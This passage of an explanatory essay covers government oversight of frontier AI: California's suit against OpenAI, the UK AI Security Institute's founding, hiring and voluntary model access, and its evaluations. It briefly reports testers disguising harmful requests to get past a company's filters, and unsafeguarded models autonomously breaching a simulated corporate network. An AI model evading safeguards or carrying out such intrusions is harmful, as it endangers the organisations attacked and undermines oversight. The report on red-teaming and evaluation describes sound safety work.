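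The strongest American action against an AI company over the Hugging Face attack came from California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

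California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. If the state wins, the court will have to decide what counts as safe testing, and supporters of a ban doubt that governments can make such detailed judgments.

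## The creation of the UK AI Safety Institute

Governments need people who understand advanced AI whether they mean to ban it or regulate it. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said the technology was so complicated that "there's no one in the government who could get it right." Many pessimists also expected officials to notice AI late, fail to understand it and be unable to hire anyone who did. Britain tested these predictions that year when it set up what became the AI Safety Institute, a team of researchers inside a ministry who evaluate the most capable AI models.

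### From one researcher to an institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers modeled it on the Vaccine Taskforce that Kate Bingham had chaired, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Two months earlier, he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning of the danger of "God-like AI" and calling for companies to slow the race to build it.

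Hogarth found about 1,500 civil servants in the technology department and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them, compared with Rajkumar's three. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years. This measure is flattering because it gives full weight to people who had other jobs, such as the research director, who kept his post at Oxford. But the team had clearly grown very fast.

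On November 1 and 2, 2023, Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and other governments signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Sunak launched the institute there as a permanent successor to the taskforce. Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no law required it.

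All this took about seven months, and no AI disaster had prompted it. The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, by contrast, came more than six years after the pandemic began. The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should, because a new research team takes nothing away from anyone, and AI companies had little reason to lobby against a body that could only ask for their help.

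### Hiring outside the usual rules

At first the taskforce had few formal exemptions. The Treasury controlled its spending, as it did the rest of the department's, and the usual conflict-of-interest rules applied. Its main advantage was Sunak's attention. He released Oliver Ilott, a senior official in his own office, to run it. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, which suggests that the taskforce moved quickly more because of Sunak's backing than because it had a different kind of official.

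The larger exemption concerned hiring. British civil servants are normally hired through open competition, while AI researchers are used to starting work about a week after they apply. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), published by the commission, describes the solution, called "Class Approvals." The institute could appoint a small number of people without open competition if the jobs were of an agreed type and the candidates passed several technical and behavioral interviews. The commission monitored the results, raised the limit on these appointments and then offered the arrangement to other public bodies.

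The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. In 2024 it opened an office in San Francisco to recruit more technical staff. One of its job advertisements places a research role outside the government's standard pay scale for digital staff. The institute still pays less than private companies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

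By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT 2026). The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Its senior researchers had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so the forecast that governments could not hire such people was wrong, at least in Britain.

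Officials chose to exempt the institute from normal government procedures, as they did with Operation Warp Speed, and they can do so again, even if a skeptic could attribute the institute's success to those exemptions. Making such exceptions on a larger scale would be harder. A hundred specialists can test the models of a handful of companies, but a government that wanted to inspect every business using AI would need thousands of staff and could not hire most of them as exceptions.

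### What the tests found

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of models that were already on sale. In December 2025 it pooled two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The tests included hacking tasks, each graded by the experience a person would need to complete it. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* states that models completed under 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50 percent in 2025. They also completed some tasks that had previously required a decade of experience.

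In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download and modify, with those of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. The latest open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, a company's limits on a closed model will delay hackers by only a few months, until they can get similar help from an open one.

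A harder test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research to steal. Staff spent five months building it. The first time the institute used the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra breached the network in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, both models carried out original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen models do before.

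The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A real attacker would face both obstacles. The institute still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling," because the new behavior suggested that the models could do more than the test had shown.

The institute's staff had expected Zero Energy to last for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Their own measurements help explain why this was hard to predict. The institute had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which is more than fivefold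 growth a year. At that rate, the length of task a model can complete more than doubles while staff build a test that takes five months.

### Whether companies changed anything

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's tests had found many weaknesses in AI models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies decide what to release. Both claims come from the government, which funds the institute.

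The companies have provided better evidence. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests to get past its filters, and that it had redesigned its safeguards as a result. OpenAI described similar fixes after the British team tested its protections against biological misuse. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but they also had to admit that outsiders had gotten past their safeguards.

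There is no comparable public evidence that the institute has ever stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own tests. The institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra before launch but published the Zero Energy result about two weeks after it. OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards than the one the institute tested. This does not show that the test led to the stricter safeguards, since testers often ask for a model without safeguards to see what it can do.

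### Access by consent

The institute has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. It depends on voluntary agreements, which failed on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access.

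Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official explained the request to *Politico* by saying "they're American companies." Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. On October 12 Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports him saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

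The Biden administration announced the institute's American counterpart during the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Although the British institute is better funded, the White House could cut off its testers with a request.

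| Testing body | Size | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Companies' consent |
| American center | About $10 million a year | Companies' consent, with pressure from the White House |
| EU evaluation unit | 36 people | Legal powers, with fines |

A British law could require companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organizations. It might also miss models that companies use internally. According to Inc. Russia, the institute has warned that companies increasingly use their best models this way for months before release and may never release some of them. To cover all these models, the law would have to apply to more than sales, and Britain would still struggle to enforce it against a company whose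 staff and computers are in California.

Britain has not passed even the simpler law. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned a bill that would have covered the most capable models and given the institute more independence from ministers. Instead, in February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, hacking and crime. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* specified that it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Jackson saw this as a turn away from caution. But the institute still studies whether AI systems might evade human control, the risk that most concerns rationalists.

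After the hacking incidents of 2026, Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary. In October he promised changes to a cybersecurity bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents. A policy specialist at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* Such bills rarely pass without government support.

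Dependence on companies might also make the institute reluctant to criticize them, as Stigler's theory of capture would predict. So far there is little sign of this. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in late November 2026, the institute's directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work for much more capable systems.

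### What the skeptics did

Some people from the rationalist and effective-altruist world joined or helped the institute. Paul Christiano, whose list of disagreements with Yudkowsky started the LessWrong argument over pandemic responses, sat on the taskforce's first advisory board. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart. The taskforce also hired researchers who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and it worked with the group that later became METR. These people evidently thought government work was worth doing, though many had probably never shared Yudkowsky's pessimism.

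Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Krakovna about the pandemic, wrote in a November 2023 LessWrong post, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, that many stories about AI disaster wrongly assumed that society would ignore the danger until too late. His leading example was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The British institute is better evidence for his view, because it has survived two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party.

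In January 2024, MIRI also announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that technical work was going too slowly, and it saw that the public and politicians had become more willing to discuss the danger since ChatGPT. The new priorities did not imply a higher opinion of governments, and the ban MIRI wants would require much more of them than testing models does.

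Yudkowsky forecast that a government like Britain's would probably prepare for AI no better than it had for pandemics, and it is difficult to judge whether he was right. Unlike before 2020, Britain now has a large expert team that examines the danger as it develops and reports to the prime minister. But Britain was rated highly for readiness before the pandemic, and its ministers still failed to act in time.

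### Noticing, deciding and acting

The institute is good evidence that a government can notice a danger early. In November 2026 its directors told Burnham that AI could outgrow people's ability to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty. He quoted the warning to a committee of Parliament. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that week.

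Awareness of AI risk may not extend very far. DSIT's annual report lists the ten main risks the department faced in March 2026, which include the collapse of a university and outages of public websites but not loss of control over AI. The list covers risks to the department's own goals rather than every danger to the country, but the institute is part of the department.

Britain also carried out its decision well, since it wanted a team that could test frontier models and had one within a few years. That success does not show that the government could inspect data centers or enforce a ban, which would require legal powers and cooperation from other countries.

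The government's response to outside advice is harder to judge. Ministers listened to people like Hogarth when they created the institute, and several outside researchers who had warned about AI now work in government as advisers. But Burnham's main answer to the November letter was to seek an agreement among the G20 countries at a summit in November 2027. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then. The institute plans to publish draft safety standards much sooner, but they will be voluntary.

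The least tested question is whether ministers would decide well if the institute told them that a model was too dangerous to release. In October Narayan told AI companies that they should "not release the system" if they could not control the risks. If a company released it anyway, Britain would have no AI law to stop it.
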